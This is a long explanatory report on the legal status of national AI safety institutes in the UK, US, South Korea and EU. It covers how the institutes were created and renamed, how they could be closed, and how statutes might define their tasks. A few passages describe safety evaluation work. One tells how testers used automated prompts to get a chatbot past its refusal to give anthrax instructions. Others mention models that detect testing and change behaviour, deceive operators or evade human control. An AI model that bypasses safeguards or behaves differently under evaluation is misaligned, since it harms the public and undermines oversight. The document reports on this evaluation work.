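# Putting a national AI safety institute on a statutory footing: what legal status changes and why governments do it

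## What AI safety institutes do and what a statutory footing means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises the state. Britain founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The American one, a center in the Commerce Department, has also changed its name. Ministers or officials set up most of these bodies without an act of the legislature that named them, defined their work or gave them powers. In most of these countries, the legislature is not known to have passed such an act since.

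Putting an institute on a statutory footing means passing an act of that kind. The phrase covers several steps, and a legislature can take one without the rest. Which step matters most depends on what the institute does from day to day and how much of that work needs someone else's permission.

### Testing, research and advice

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the template for most later institutes. Ministers gave the British institute three initial jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

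The paper defines an evaluation as a thorough assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. Ministers expected the early evaluations to cover four areas: whether the system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon; whether it harms society more slowly, through manipulation or biased output; whether its safeguards hold when a determined person attacks them; and whether it shows abilities that could let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

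A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express describes how four experts at the UK institute tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. This is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points before real attackers do. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. After a test, the testers tell the company what they found, and the company tries to fix it and reports back. In other tests, the institute gives a model a hard task, without trying to trick it, and measures how far it gets. One such task is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human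 hacker 20 hours.

The timing of a test determines whether the developer has to agree to it. Once a model has been released, an evaluator can usually get access the way any customer does. In July 2026 the US center evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its use in cyberattacks, its biological risks and how easily its safeguards could be bypassed, as 김 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. Pre-deployment testing, where the evaluator examines a model before release, requires the developer's agreement because only the developer has the model. This testing allows the company to repair a flaw before anybody exploits it, and the government to learn about a dangerous ability before the public has access to it. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it held the model back from the public for fear of what it could do to computer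 networks. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States that got access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

An institute has limited power to act on a bad result. The British founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not certify any system as safe, and that it would hold no responsibility for decisions about release. So the team that extracts an anthrax recipe from a model can warn the developer and ministers, but it has no formal role after that. The paper also stated that an evaluation may miss some of what a model can do. The Indian Express reported that companies do not tell the researchers how the leading models are trained and created.

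Research takes up much of the remaining effort. Some of it examines the tests themselves, for instance whether a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, which would make the results hard to trust. Other research examines effects on people. The UK institute, for example, published a study finding that chatbots can shift political opinions. Institutes publish some of this work and share some only with certain agencies and companies. Advising the government is their least visible job. Under its founding paper, the UK institute was to keep the officials who track AI risk for the government up to date on frontier AI development, and to give other departments technical support.

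Institutes also work on standards, meaning agreed ways of testing and describing AI systems. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists contributions by the UK institute to the international standards body ISO, the G7 and the network that links the national institutes. The UK institute's software required no legislation and may have done more than its committee work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the open-source testing framework that the UK institute wrote.

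### Why the first institutes came without a law

The UK institute grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That November he hosted governments and companies at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety, where he announced the institute. The companies at the summit agreed that governments should test their models before release. By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had reported that it had begun such testing with models from leading developers.

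The institute went from announcement to working tests in about three months because ministers built it from a government taskforce on advanced AI that had existed since that spring. PublicTechnology's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’* describes how they turned the taskforce's research and evaluation arm into the institute and left its other functions in the science department. Parliament received a policy paper and did not have to vote on a bill.

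South Korea set up its AI safety institute first and gave it a legal basis afterwards. The institute opened in November 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Lawmakers had introduced a comprehensive AI bill in 2021, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* reports that by late 2024 about twenty competing bills were before the National Assembly, and a committee merged them into one. The Assembly passed the merged bill in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The difference in speed is a limited guide, because the Act regulates a whole industry. A short bill that only founded an institute would presumably have moved faster, though no parliament was likely to pass one in three months.

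Governments probably had reasons besides speed for choosing the executive route. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would prove useful, and the British paper described the three functions as initial ones that the institute would adjust as the field changed. An act that listed them in detail might have needed amending within a year or two. Companies had also just promised to cooperate, which made a legal power to compel them seem less urgent than it does now. The drawback of the executive route is that a later minister can reverse an earlier minister's decisions without legislation.

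### Being named, being able to compel, being protected

People who want an institute on a statutory footing may want any of three things.

A statutory footing can mean three things. An act can name the institute and give it tasks. It can empower the institute to demand information or access to a model from companies, with a penalty for refusal. It can also protect the institute from ministers by limiting their freedom to dismiss its head, steer its findings, hold back its reports or close it down. The effect of naming the institute depends on whether the act requires the government to have one or merely allows it. Ministers must go back to the legislature to abolish the institute only if the act requires it.

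South Korea shows that an institute can gain little from being named in a statute. Article 12 of the amended Act is headed "AI Safety Institute", according to the contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Accounts differ on whether the article itself creates the institute. According to a note accompanying the translation by CSET, an American think tank, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the law "establishes" one. In the paraphrase by the Vietnamese legal journal Pháp luật và Phát triển, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), the science minister "may establish" one. If the paraphrase is right, the Act leaves the institute's existence to the minister.

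On the available accounts, the Korean institute has no power to compel companies to do anything. Its tasks, in the journal's paraphrase, are analysing risks, researching policy, evaluation methods and standards, cooperating with other countries and supporting the safe operation of AI systems. The Act gives powers of compulsion to the science ministry. Under Article 40, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ministry can inspect premises and make a company hand over data when it suspects a breach of certain duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $21,000. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine, though the ministry has indicated that it will grant a year's grace first. This power to examine a company's records when a breach is suspected is much narrower than a standing right to test a model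 before its release.

The Korean institute also lacks protection. It operates as an affiliate of a larger research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. In September 2026, eight months after the Act took effect, the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon argued that this arrangement held back hiring and independent evaluation, and he called for an amendment giving the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over its staff, as 김 reported. Other amendments would add powers, but not necessarily for the institute. One bill from August 2026 would let the state designate and manage high-risk models, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, a survey of the pending bills.

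The European Union has the opposite combination. Its AI Office uses compulsory powers that the AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission over developers of general-purpose models, so companies have reason to take its letters seriously. But the office is part of the Commission and answers to the same political leadership as any other department there. No rule protects its head if a commissioner dislikes the office's conclusions.

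An institute's staff can use a power to compel even if the law doesn't mention the institute. British courts have accepted since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that civil servants may use powers Parliament has given to their minister. Parliament could therefore let the science secretary demand access to unreleased models, and the staff of the UK institute, who work in the secretary's department, could make those demands. Nobody in the department has such a power at present. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute depends on the companies' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. Their concern is access, and an act that secured it might leave the institute's own legal status unchanged.

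A public body can have protection without the power to compel others. In 2008 Parliament created the Climate Change Committee as a separate body to advise on emissions targets, but gave it no power to order companies to cut emissions. Protection doesn't require a founding statute either. The BBC rests on a royal charter, which sets out how it governs itself and keeps ministers at some distance. As far as is known, no AI safety institute has an arrangement like either of these, but nothing about the work rules one out.

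### Ten governments compared

The table shows how ten governments stood on these points in early December 2026. "None known" is weaker than "no" because no official text confirms the negative. Japan is the easiest case to misread because it has an AI act, but the chapter headings in the official text, Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), include one for an AI Strategy Headquarters and none for a safety institute. Entries in the last column that describe how a government first set up its institute are background and do not amount to legal protection.

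| Institute | Named in an act? | Power to compel? | Protected from ministers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No | No | No; part of the science department |
| US | None known; bills proposed | None known | None known; part of a Commerce Department agency |
| South Korea | Yes, in Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | None known; the ministry has powers to investigate | No; affiliate of a larger research body |
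| EU (AI Office) | Yes, in the AI Act | Yes, through the Commission's powers | No; part of the Commission |
| Japan | None known | None known | None known; set up inside a government IT agency |
| Canada | None known | None known | None known; set up inside the industry department |
| Singapore | None known | None known | None known; set up at a university |
| India | None known | None known | None known; set up under a ministry's AI programme |
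| Australia | None known | None known | None known; set up inside the industry department |
| France | None known | None known | None known; set up as a network of existing state bodies |

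## How an institute is created, renamed or closed

Most governments in the table run an institute that, as far as is known, no act mentions. This is usually lawful, since governments routinely open, rename and close units without asking the legislature. The legal grounds differ between Britain and the United States, and they also determine who can close the institute and how quickly.

### What a British minister may do without an act

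A body that Parliament created by statute can do only what its statute allows. In 1945 Sir Granville Ram, the government's senior legislative drafter, advised that a minister, by contrast, acts as an agent of the Crown, which has powers at common law, the law that judges have developed case by case. For a government department, he wrote, "one must look at the statutes to see what it may not do".

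Officials later stretched this advice into the "Ram doctrine", which the Treasury summed up as the idea that ministers can do anything a natural person can do unless legislation limits them. The House of Lords Constitution Committee rejected the doctrine as inaccurate in *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013), and one of its witnesses, the retired judge Sir Stephen Sedley, called it "a fabrication". Unlike a private person, a minister may not act irrationally, has to respect human rights law, and spends public money. The Treasury dropped the phrase from its guidance in July 2013, according to a Treasury minister in a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Pre-emption of Parliament* (2014). Much of the idea survived in the Treasury's spending rulebook, *Managing Public Money*. The current version of the rulebook's second chapter, included in HM Treasury's letter to departments,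 *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), states that ministers may in general do anything that legislation does not prohibit or limit.

The courts have left the limits of these powers unclear. In *ex parte C* (2000) the Court of Appeal considered a list that the health secretary kept, without statutory authority, of people unsuitable to work with children. Lady Justice Hale held that the minister could keep the list because a private person could have done so. In the *Shrewsbury* case of 2008 the same court followed that ruling, but Lord Justice Carnwath doubted the comparison with private persons. In his view the Crown may use such powers only for the public benefit and for recognisably governmental purposes. Lord Justice Richards distanced himself from those remarks.

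The common law allows the government to run an AI safety institute on either view. The institute hires scientists, rents computers and tests models with their owners' consent, as private evaluation firms do, and warning the government about dangerous technology is clearly a governmental purpose. But common law powers don't extend to compulsion. Without an act, a minister can't force a company to hand over an unreleased model any more than a private person can.

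### Paying for it: the yearly vote and the 1932 Concordat

A department needs Parliament's permission to spend as well as the power to act. Parliament gives that permission each year in a Supply and Appropriation Act, which in strict law may be enough to pay for almost anything a department does. But the Act covers the whole of government at once, and the Treasury's chief lawyer told the Lords committee that Parliament could hardly be said to scrutinise spending rigorously if departments relied on it alone.

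In the 1932 Concordat, the Treasury and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee agreed that Parliament can authorise spending through the yearly vote, but that a specific statute should normally define the powers and duties involved when ministers want a department to carry out a continuing function. The Constitution Committee described the Concordat as a "self-denying ordinance" by the Treasury. Governments have continued to accept it. In 1995, Lord Henley confirmed for the government that significant or recurring spending still required its own act (Hansard, *HL Deb 06 March 1995 vol 562 c6WA*).

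Under the current rules, departments need no specific act for routine running costs such as salaries and rent. With the Treasury's explicit consent, they may also rely on the yearly vote for an initiative that lasts no more than two years in total or costs no more than £2.75 million a year. The Treasury warns them not to treat the two years as a grace period for a service they mean to keep. A department that wants to establish a new public body must have the legislation in place first.

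The UK institute appears to fit neither of the exceptions for small or temporary work. It is three years old and has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the $10 million its US counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). It probably still complies with the rules, for two reasons. It is part of the science department and has no separate legal existence, so it doesn't count as a new public body. And the Science and Technology Act 1965 already lets ministers fund scientific research in general, which describes much of the institute's work. It is less clear how far the Act covers testing companies' products and advising other departments, and ministers are not known to have addressed this in public.

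Little would happen if the institute were found to breach the Concordat. The Concordat is not law, and no court would close the institute over it. The National Audit Office, which audits departments, could report the spending to Parliament, and the Public Accounts Committee could summon the department's top official to explain it. A minister who still wanted to go ahead could give that official a written direction, as ministers did 37 times between 1997 and the committee's report. The Concordat therefore gives Britain a lasting reason to legislate for an institute it means to keep, but does little to force it to do so.

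### The American center and the order that did not create it

American agencies can't fall back on the common law in this way. An agency needs a statute for what it does and an appropriation to pay for it. The US center has both through its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Congress founded NIST in 1901 and has since given it a broad list of functions. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added work on AI, including support for voluntary standards and for measuring how trustworthy AI systems are. The Commerce Secretary and NIST's director can largely decide how to divide that work among NIST's offices. In November 2023 the department used this freedom to set up the AI Safety Institute. Congress had still not formally authorized the center in June 2026, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan ‘Great American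 AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* traces the institute to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Secretary to have NIST develop guidelines and tests for AI, using powers NIST already had, and the department chose to do much of this through a new institute. When President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, he removed the duty to continue this work, but NIST kept the powers and money Congress had given it. The institute stayed open because closing it required a separate decision, which nobody made.

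Under the order, the department also had to require reports from companies training the largest models, using powers that Congress had granted in the Defense Production Act. The revocation ended that instruction too, but again left the powers in place. An executive order can give a unit political support, but a unit whose legal basis is its parent's statute does not need one to exist.

### Who decided each change of name

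Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, renamed the UK institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He promised that its work "won't change", according to the government statement reproduced in ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). But under the same statement, the institute would not work on bias or free speech and would gain a team on criminal misuse. Parliament did not vote on the name or the change of focus.

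In June 2025, the United States renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation through a press release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change "under the direction of President Trump" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that the center would continue to operate within the agency.

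The autumn 2026 renaming began with an order that President Trump signed on 29 September, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. It required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. The name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had appeared by 12 October in a Reuters report, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and by late November on the center's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The order required only that substitution, so somebody must have chosen the rest of the new name, but the Commerce Department is not known to have announced who did or when.

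Had Congress named the center in an act, the old name would have remained in law while officials used the new one on the website. The order covers "non-statutory documents" and applies only as far as the law permits. When the State Department carried it out, it changed official titles but left legal language alone, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Trump's order of September 2025 likewise could make "Department of War" only a secondary title, because Congress had fixed the name Department of Defense in law. In Britain, the body that Parliament created as the National Health Service Commissioning Board called itself NHS England for nine years before an act made that its legal name.

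### Closing the institute, step by step

Suppose that a British science secretary decides in January 2027 to close the UK institute. As things stand, the closure would go roughly like this:

1. The secretary clears the decision with the prime minister and the Treasury. No act has to change, because none mentions the institute.
2. The secretary tells Parliament, probably in a written statement. MPs can protest, but the closure does not depend on a vote.
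3. The department moves the staff to other posts or makes them redundant. Employment law sets the pace here: an employer planning 100 or more redundancies within 90 days must start consulting staff representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect.
4. The department ends its computing contracts and its voluntary access agreements with AI companies, and decides who keeps the test results.
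5. It spends what is left of the year's money on other work that Parliament's vote covers, and leaves the institute out of the next request.

A determined minister could probably finish this in a few months. Someone could challenge the decision in court, but they would have to argue that the minister had acted irrationally or unfairly, not that the minister lacked the power to make it.

In Washington, the Commerce Secretary could order the institute closed, with or without an instruction from the president. NIST would then reassign or dismiss the staff. Congress gets slightly more warning than Parliament does. The yearly spending acts that cover the Commerce Department have long required it to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before it uses money to eliminate a program or to reorganize or rename an office. The committees can object and use the next year's funding as leverage,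 but the department does not need their approval.

Now suppose that an act reads "there is to be an AI Security Institute" and gives it tasks. A secretary who decides in January to close the institute then has to ask Parliament for a repeal. The government has to draft a bill, find time for it and take it through both Houses, and the secretary has to keep the institute going until the bill becomes law. A minister who shut it anyway would risk a court ruling like the one against Michael Howard, a home secretary in the 1990s. Parliament had enacted a compensation scheme that Howard had not yet brought into force, and he tried to bypass it by setting up a cheaper one under the Crown's own powers. In the *Fire Brigades Union* case of 1995, the judges ruled that he had acted unlawfully.

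An American president in the same position would need both chambers of Congress to pass a repeal, which usually takes 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. Congress used to let presidents submit plans for reorganising agencies under a faster procedure, but that authority lapsed in 1984.

If the act only allows the minister to have an institute, as the Korean one may, the five steps apply almost unchanged.

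### Does a statute make a body last?

Much of the American case for codification is that a statute would help the center last. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has drafted a bill to codify the center, told a House hearing that it is "unhealthy" for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported. The center's survival through a change of president without a statute to protect it weakens this argument. But one case is weak evidence, and other bodies provide a better test.

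Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky long-term research, has unusually explicit protection against closure. The 2022 act that created it lets ministers dissolve it by regulations, which is much quicker than passing a new act, but only from February 2032, ten years after the act became law. That delay was sensible for an agency whose projects may take a decade to succeed or fail, and a similar one would suit an institute that needs to hire scientists who have better-paid offers elsewhere. However, no Parliament can bind a later one, so a government with a majority could still pass a short act abolishing the agency at any time. The 2022 act also permits ministers to fund the agency without fixing a sum, so they could cut its funding until it can't operate.

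A sunset clause makes an act, or a body created by an act, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This means the body's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to close it. When Congress did not renew the authority of the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, by the end of June 2015, the bank could manage its existing loans but make no new ones for five months. Drafters of an AI law have a decent reason to want a sunset, because a list of tests written in one year may be out of date three years later. But a sunset could leave an institute worse off than having no act at all, because its survival would depend on a divided legislature agreeing in time, while an informal unit carries on until somebody decides to stop it. It would be safer to apply the expiry date only to the list of tasks. The multi-year authorizations of money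 common in American bills are not sunset clauses, since a body can continue after they expire if Congress keeps appropriating funds.

NHS England shows how long a statute can delay a body's legal abolition, and how much a government can change in the meantime. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that the government would abolish the body, which runs much of the health service in England. Parliament had created NHS England and given it its functions by statute, so the government needed an act to abolish it, and ministers expected the whole process to take about two years. They started making changes before the act was passed. The chief executive left within weeks, and the government set out to merge the body's leadership with the health department's and to halve the two organisations' combined staff. Parliament would still have a bill to debate and amend, but much of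 the organisation would already have changed by then.

An agency recognised in statute can still be dismantled, as USAID, the American foreign aid agency, was in 2025. President Kennedy set it up by executive order in 1961, and in 1998 Congress passed a law recognising it as an agency within the executive branch. This gave it stronger formal protection than any AI safety institute has. In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze foreign aid. Within weeks it had put most of the agency's staff on leave, shut the headquarters and made the Secretary of State its acting head. By March it had cancelled more than 80 per cent of the agency's programs, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained, although Congress had not repealed the 1998 law.

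Opponents sued, and on 18 March a federal judge in Maryland, Theodore Chuang, found that dismantling USAID probably violated the Constitution, partly because the decision belonged to Congress. Ten days later an appeals court suspended his order while the government appealed. By then staff were leaving and the contracts had been cancelled, and a ruling couldn't easily restore either. The statute gave the agency's defenders a legal argument they would have lacked if USAID had rested on the 1961 executive order alone, but it didn't save the agency.

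A statute can still protect an institute from a government that merely wants to save money or has lost interest, since that government may well decide that a repeal isn't worth the time. Indifference is probably a more likely cause of closure than hostility. The protection is much weaker against a hostile government. USAID was a political target, and the administration was willing to be sued. An AI safety institute would be easier to dismantle than USAID was. It has far fewer people, most of whom could find other work within a month, and its access to models depends on working relationships that a replacement team would have to rebuild.

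A body can also remain in law but be unable to work. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed US federal employees, needs at least two of its three members to decide a case. It lost that quorum in January 2017 and had no members at all from March 2019, because presidents and senators had failed to fill the seats. It regained a quorum in March 2022, when more than 3,500 cases were waiting. The US center has a milder version of this problem. It has had no permanent director for months, and the head of NIST doubles as its acting director. In October, CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. An act that only named the center would not have prevented the vacancy or the planned moves.

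Drafters can make this kind of neglect harder by setting deadlines for statutory duties. A judge can determine whether an institute sent the legislature a report by 31 March, as its act required, but would struggle to say whether a body with four staff and an acting head still counts as an institute.

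## What the law tells the institute to do

An act can require a government to keep an AI safety institute without requiring the institute to test anything. The rest of the act sets the institute's tasks, and whether a later minister can drop them may depend on a verb or a definition.

### Objects, duties, powers and definitions

Many acts that create a public body include an objects clause, a sentence or two on what the body is for. The clause rarely requires specific actions, but courts use it to judge how officials apply the rest of the act. In *Padfield* (1968), a British agriculture minister had refused to send a complaint from dairy farmers about milk prices to an investigating committee. The act appeared to leave the choice to him. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that he had to use his discretion to promote the act's policy and objects, not to frustrate them.

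An objects clause gives less guidance when its goals conflict. Article 1 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in CSET's translation, includes both protecting human rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness as goals. A ministry choosing between caution and speed could usually cite one of these goals to support either.

A statute can give the institute specific duties and powers. A duty, written as "must" or "shall", requires the institute to act, while a power, written as "may", lets it choose whether to act. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is a replacement text for a bill to put the US center into law. It provides that the center's director "shall" evaluate AI systems but "may" publish the results, so the director could comply while keeping the findings secret.

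A court can enforce a duty only if the wording is precise enough. It could order the director to publish a definition within 180 days, as the House text requires. A judge would find it much harder to say how much work satisfies a duty to "measure risks". British courts call a loosely worded duty like this a target duty and seldom order a body to meet it in full. The US Supreme Court set a similar rule in a 2004 case about wilderness land in Utah, holding that judges can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires.

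Courts can strike down what a statutory body does outside its functions. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords ruled that a London council had no power to trade interest-rate swaps (contracts whose value changes with interest rates), so the swaps were void. Courts allow a body to do what is reasonably incidental to its functions, so an institute with a duty to evaluate models could rent computers. But it might struggle to justify a study of data-centre security if its act mentioned only models.

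The UK institute doesn't face this limit today because it relies on the minister's wide common law powers. Parliament could impose the limit by accident if it turned the institute into a separate body with a short list of functions. If Parliament instead gave the functions to the science secretary and left the institute in the department, the secretary could still use common law powers for work that the act didn't cover. The US center would similarly stay inside NIST and could draw on NIST's broader functions.

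### How ministers changed the tasks in 2025

When Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute in February 2025, he removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit, although the founding paper had included biased output. A new government can reasonably make that choice, and a small team can't study everything. But the boundary is not sharp, because the institute's research on how chatbots shift political opinions is related to free speech.

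A statute would have stopped Kyle only if its wording had been specific. If an act had required the institute to assess "harm to society, including biased output", he would have needed Parliament to amend it. If the act had only allowed the institute to assess such harm, he could probably have told it to work on something else. Under a general duty to assess the risks of AI, the institute could have dropped bias and still complied by assessing other risks.

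In Washington, Howard Lutnick redirected the center in a June 2025 statement towards security risks, foreign AI systems and voluntary agreements with companies. He also told it to resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted the center to concentrate on standards, which are NIST's traditional business. A science adviser has no formal authority over the Commerce Department, but the officials who run it answer to the same president, and no act required them to continue any particular kind of test. The center continued to test for security risks, as with GLM-5.2 in July 2026, but officials chose to do this and their successors could stop.

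### Two American bills and a Korean article

Two bills in Congress differ on whether the center should focus on standards or security. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the center the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, which is close to what Kratsios wanted. The House Science Committee's bill begins with measuring the risks of AI systems, including risks to national and economic security. The committee approved its bill unanimously in June 2026 (Roll Call, 2026), but neither bill is known to have become law.

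The Senate bill gives the center 17 functions. Several are work that a safety institute would expect to do, such as supporting red-teaming and examining safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Others are less closely related to safety. The center would help to compile a list of priority occupations for training, examine weaknesses in the supply of computer chips, and look at how the government could use AI against fraud. The center "shall" carry out these functions, so they are duties, and a small staff would have to spread its time across all of them or neglect some. The functions "include" these 17, so the director could add a related task without an amendment.

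The House text has fewer tasks, most of them concerning security. The director would have to evaluate systems from the United States and foreign adversaries, compare their capabilities, and set up a process for companies to volunteer their systems for testing. The director would also be entitled to take part in any White House process on AI policy. A final item covers any other action the director considers necessary for the center's activities, which makes the mandate easy to extend.

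South Korea's Article 12 is a different kind of provision because it belongs to an Act that regulates companies, while the institute mostly supplies expertise. According to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute's purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), an American think tank's analysis that is critical of the Act's regulatory side, recommends amending the article so that the institute can also test models already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. The recommendation suggests the present wording doesn't clearly cover such work.

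The three texts also differ in how they define the systems the institute covers. In CSET's translation, the Korean Act defines an AI system as one that infers results such as predictions or decisions "with various levels of autonomy and adaptability". ITIF objects that this would cover statistical models in spreadsheets. The objection is serious where the definition determines which companies must obey a rule. It matters much less for an institute with no power to compel, because an overly broad definition then places no burden on a spreadsheet company.

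The U.S. Senate bill also uses a broad definition, covering systems that generate outputs such as predictions or decisions and that operate with some autonomy. But the definition applies to only one part of the bill, and the center's functions are inserted into a different act, the one that governs NIST, without repeating it. Courts would probably apply the same definition there. The House bill leaves the boundary to the agency. Most of its evaluation duties apply to "covered" systems, and the agency would publish a definition of those within 180 days and update it when the director saw fit, after coordinating with intelligence and cybersecurity officials.

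The most striking omission is loss of human control, which the British paper of 2023 named but neither American bill mentions among the center's tasks. The seven threats named in the House bill, such as tampering with a model or jailbreaking it (getting round its safeguards), all involve someone attacking or misusing a system. The Senate bill comes closest by making "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities" a priority of a separate testing program, which the Commerce and Energy departments would run together. The general wording about "risks" in South Korea's law left the Korea AI Safety Institute free to fill the gap itself. Its *AI Safety Assessment* includes models that could circumvent human oversight among its examples of risks that need management at the national level.

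Neither American text requires the center to study bias, and none of the three texts gives an institute a say in whether a company may release a model.

| | Senate bill | House text | South Korea, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Measuring risks, sharing information, keeping US leadership | Protecting life, body and property from AI risks |
| Main tasks | 17 functions, from red-teaming to a list of occupations | Security evaluations, voluntary testing agreements, comparison with foreign systems | Risk analysis, evaluation methods, international cooperation |
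| Systems covered | Broad definition in the bill | Agency defines and updates "covered" systems | Broad definition in the Act |
| Room for new tasks | Yes, the list is open | Yes, at the director's discretion | Yes, through the general wording on risk |
| Expiry | Joint testing program after seven years; center permanent | Whole provision after five years | None known |

### Does a fixed mandate go out of date?

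The usual argument against writing tasks into law is that AI changes faster than legislatures do. The best evidence for this comes from South Korea. In *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Korean newspaper Financial News reported a growing view that debate on amending the Act should begin the day it took effect, because lawmakers had written it before they fully understood how fast the technology was moving. The Assembly had already amended it. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that lawmakers merged nine bills into one amendment on 30 December 2025, largely to give a legal basis to projects the government had announced since the Act passed.

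Within months, the science ministry opened an early review of the Act, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* records that the government also amended the enforcement decree, which contains the Act's detailed rules, in July 2026, six months after issuing it.

This is weaker evidence about an institute's mandate than it seems. According to MLex's summary, the December amendment confirmed a new name for the presidential AI committee, provided for a national research institute, and dealt with public-sector use of AI and access for disabled people. None of this suggests that the safety institute's tasks had become outdated. The amendment also shows that South Korea can change its Act quickly. The objection is stronger in the United States, where versions of the Senate bill have been before Congress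 since 2024 without becoming law, so correcting the act once it passes may also take years.

Specific wording dates faster than broad wording. ITIF criticises a neighbouring article of the Korean Act for fixing research priorities in law, and recommends that the ministry keep a research plan it can revise. The list of seven threats in the House text could also become outdated, since attackers will find new ones. The House drafters reduced that risk by writing that the director's work "includes" the seven threats, so the duty would also cover new techniques. The broad categories in the British paper of 2023 have lasted better and would still make a sensible list three years later.

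Supporters of a statute answer that drafters can use a broad objects clause, let ministers amend definitions by regulation, and require a review every few years. These measures help, but each has a drawback.

A broad objects clause allows an institute to take up a new risk but doesn't require it to. Kyle could have dropped bias from the institute's work under almost any such clause. A legislature therefore has to decide which tasks it cares about enough to name in the statute.

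Regulations can be made more quickly than acts. South Korea's Act lists ten fields of "high-impact" AI, such as medical devices and loan decisions, and lets a presidential decree add others. But a power to amend a definition can usually be used to narrow it as well as widen it. Under the House Science Committee text, a director who wanted less friction with American companies could publish a narrower definition of covered systems without a vote in Congress. Allowing only additions, as South Korea does, is safer. Drafters who want ministers to be able to remove items could at least require the legislature's approval and publication of the institute's advice.

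A review requires someone to examine the mandate, but the legislature can ignore the result. The House text goes further, with a sunset clause that ends the whole provision after five years. If Congress let the provision lapse, the center could probably continue under NIST's general functions, although its opponents would argue that Congress had meant it to close. The Senate text limits the sunset to the joint testing program and requires an evaluation of that program within three years of its start, so Congress would have evidence before deciding whether to renew it.

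### A model clause and two hard cases

The following illustrative clause is written in the British style and is not taken from any bill. It combines the devices that supporters of a statute recommend.

> (1) There is to be an AI Security Institute, whose object is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI systems.
>
> (2) The Institute must assess the capabilities of advanced AI systems and the safeguards on them, and examine any serious incident such a system causes.
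>
> (3) The Institute may do anything else it considers likely to further its object.
>
> (4) "Advanced AI system" means a system with capabilities described in regulations, whether or not anyone has released it.
>
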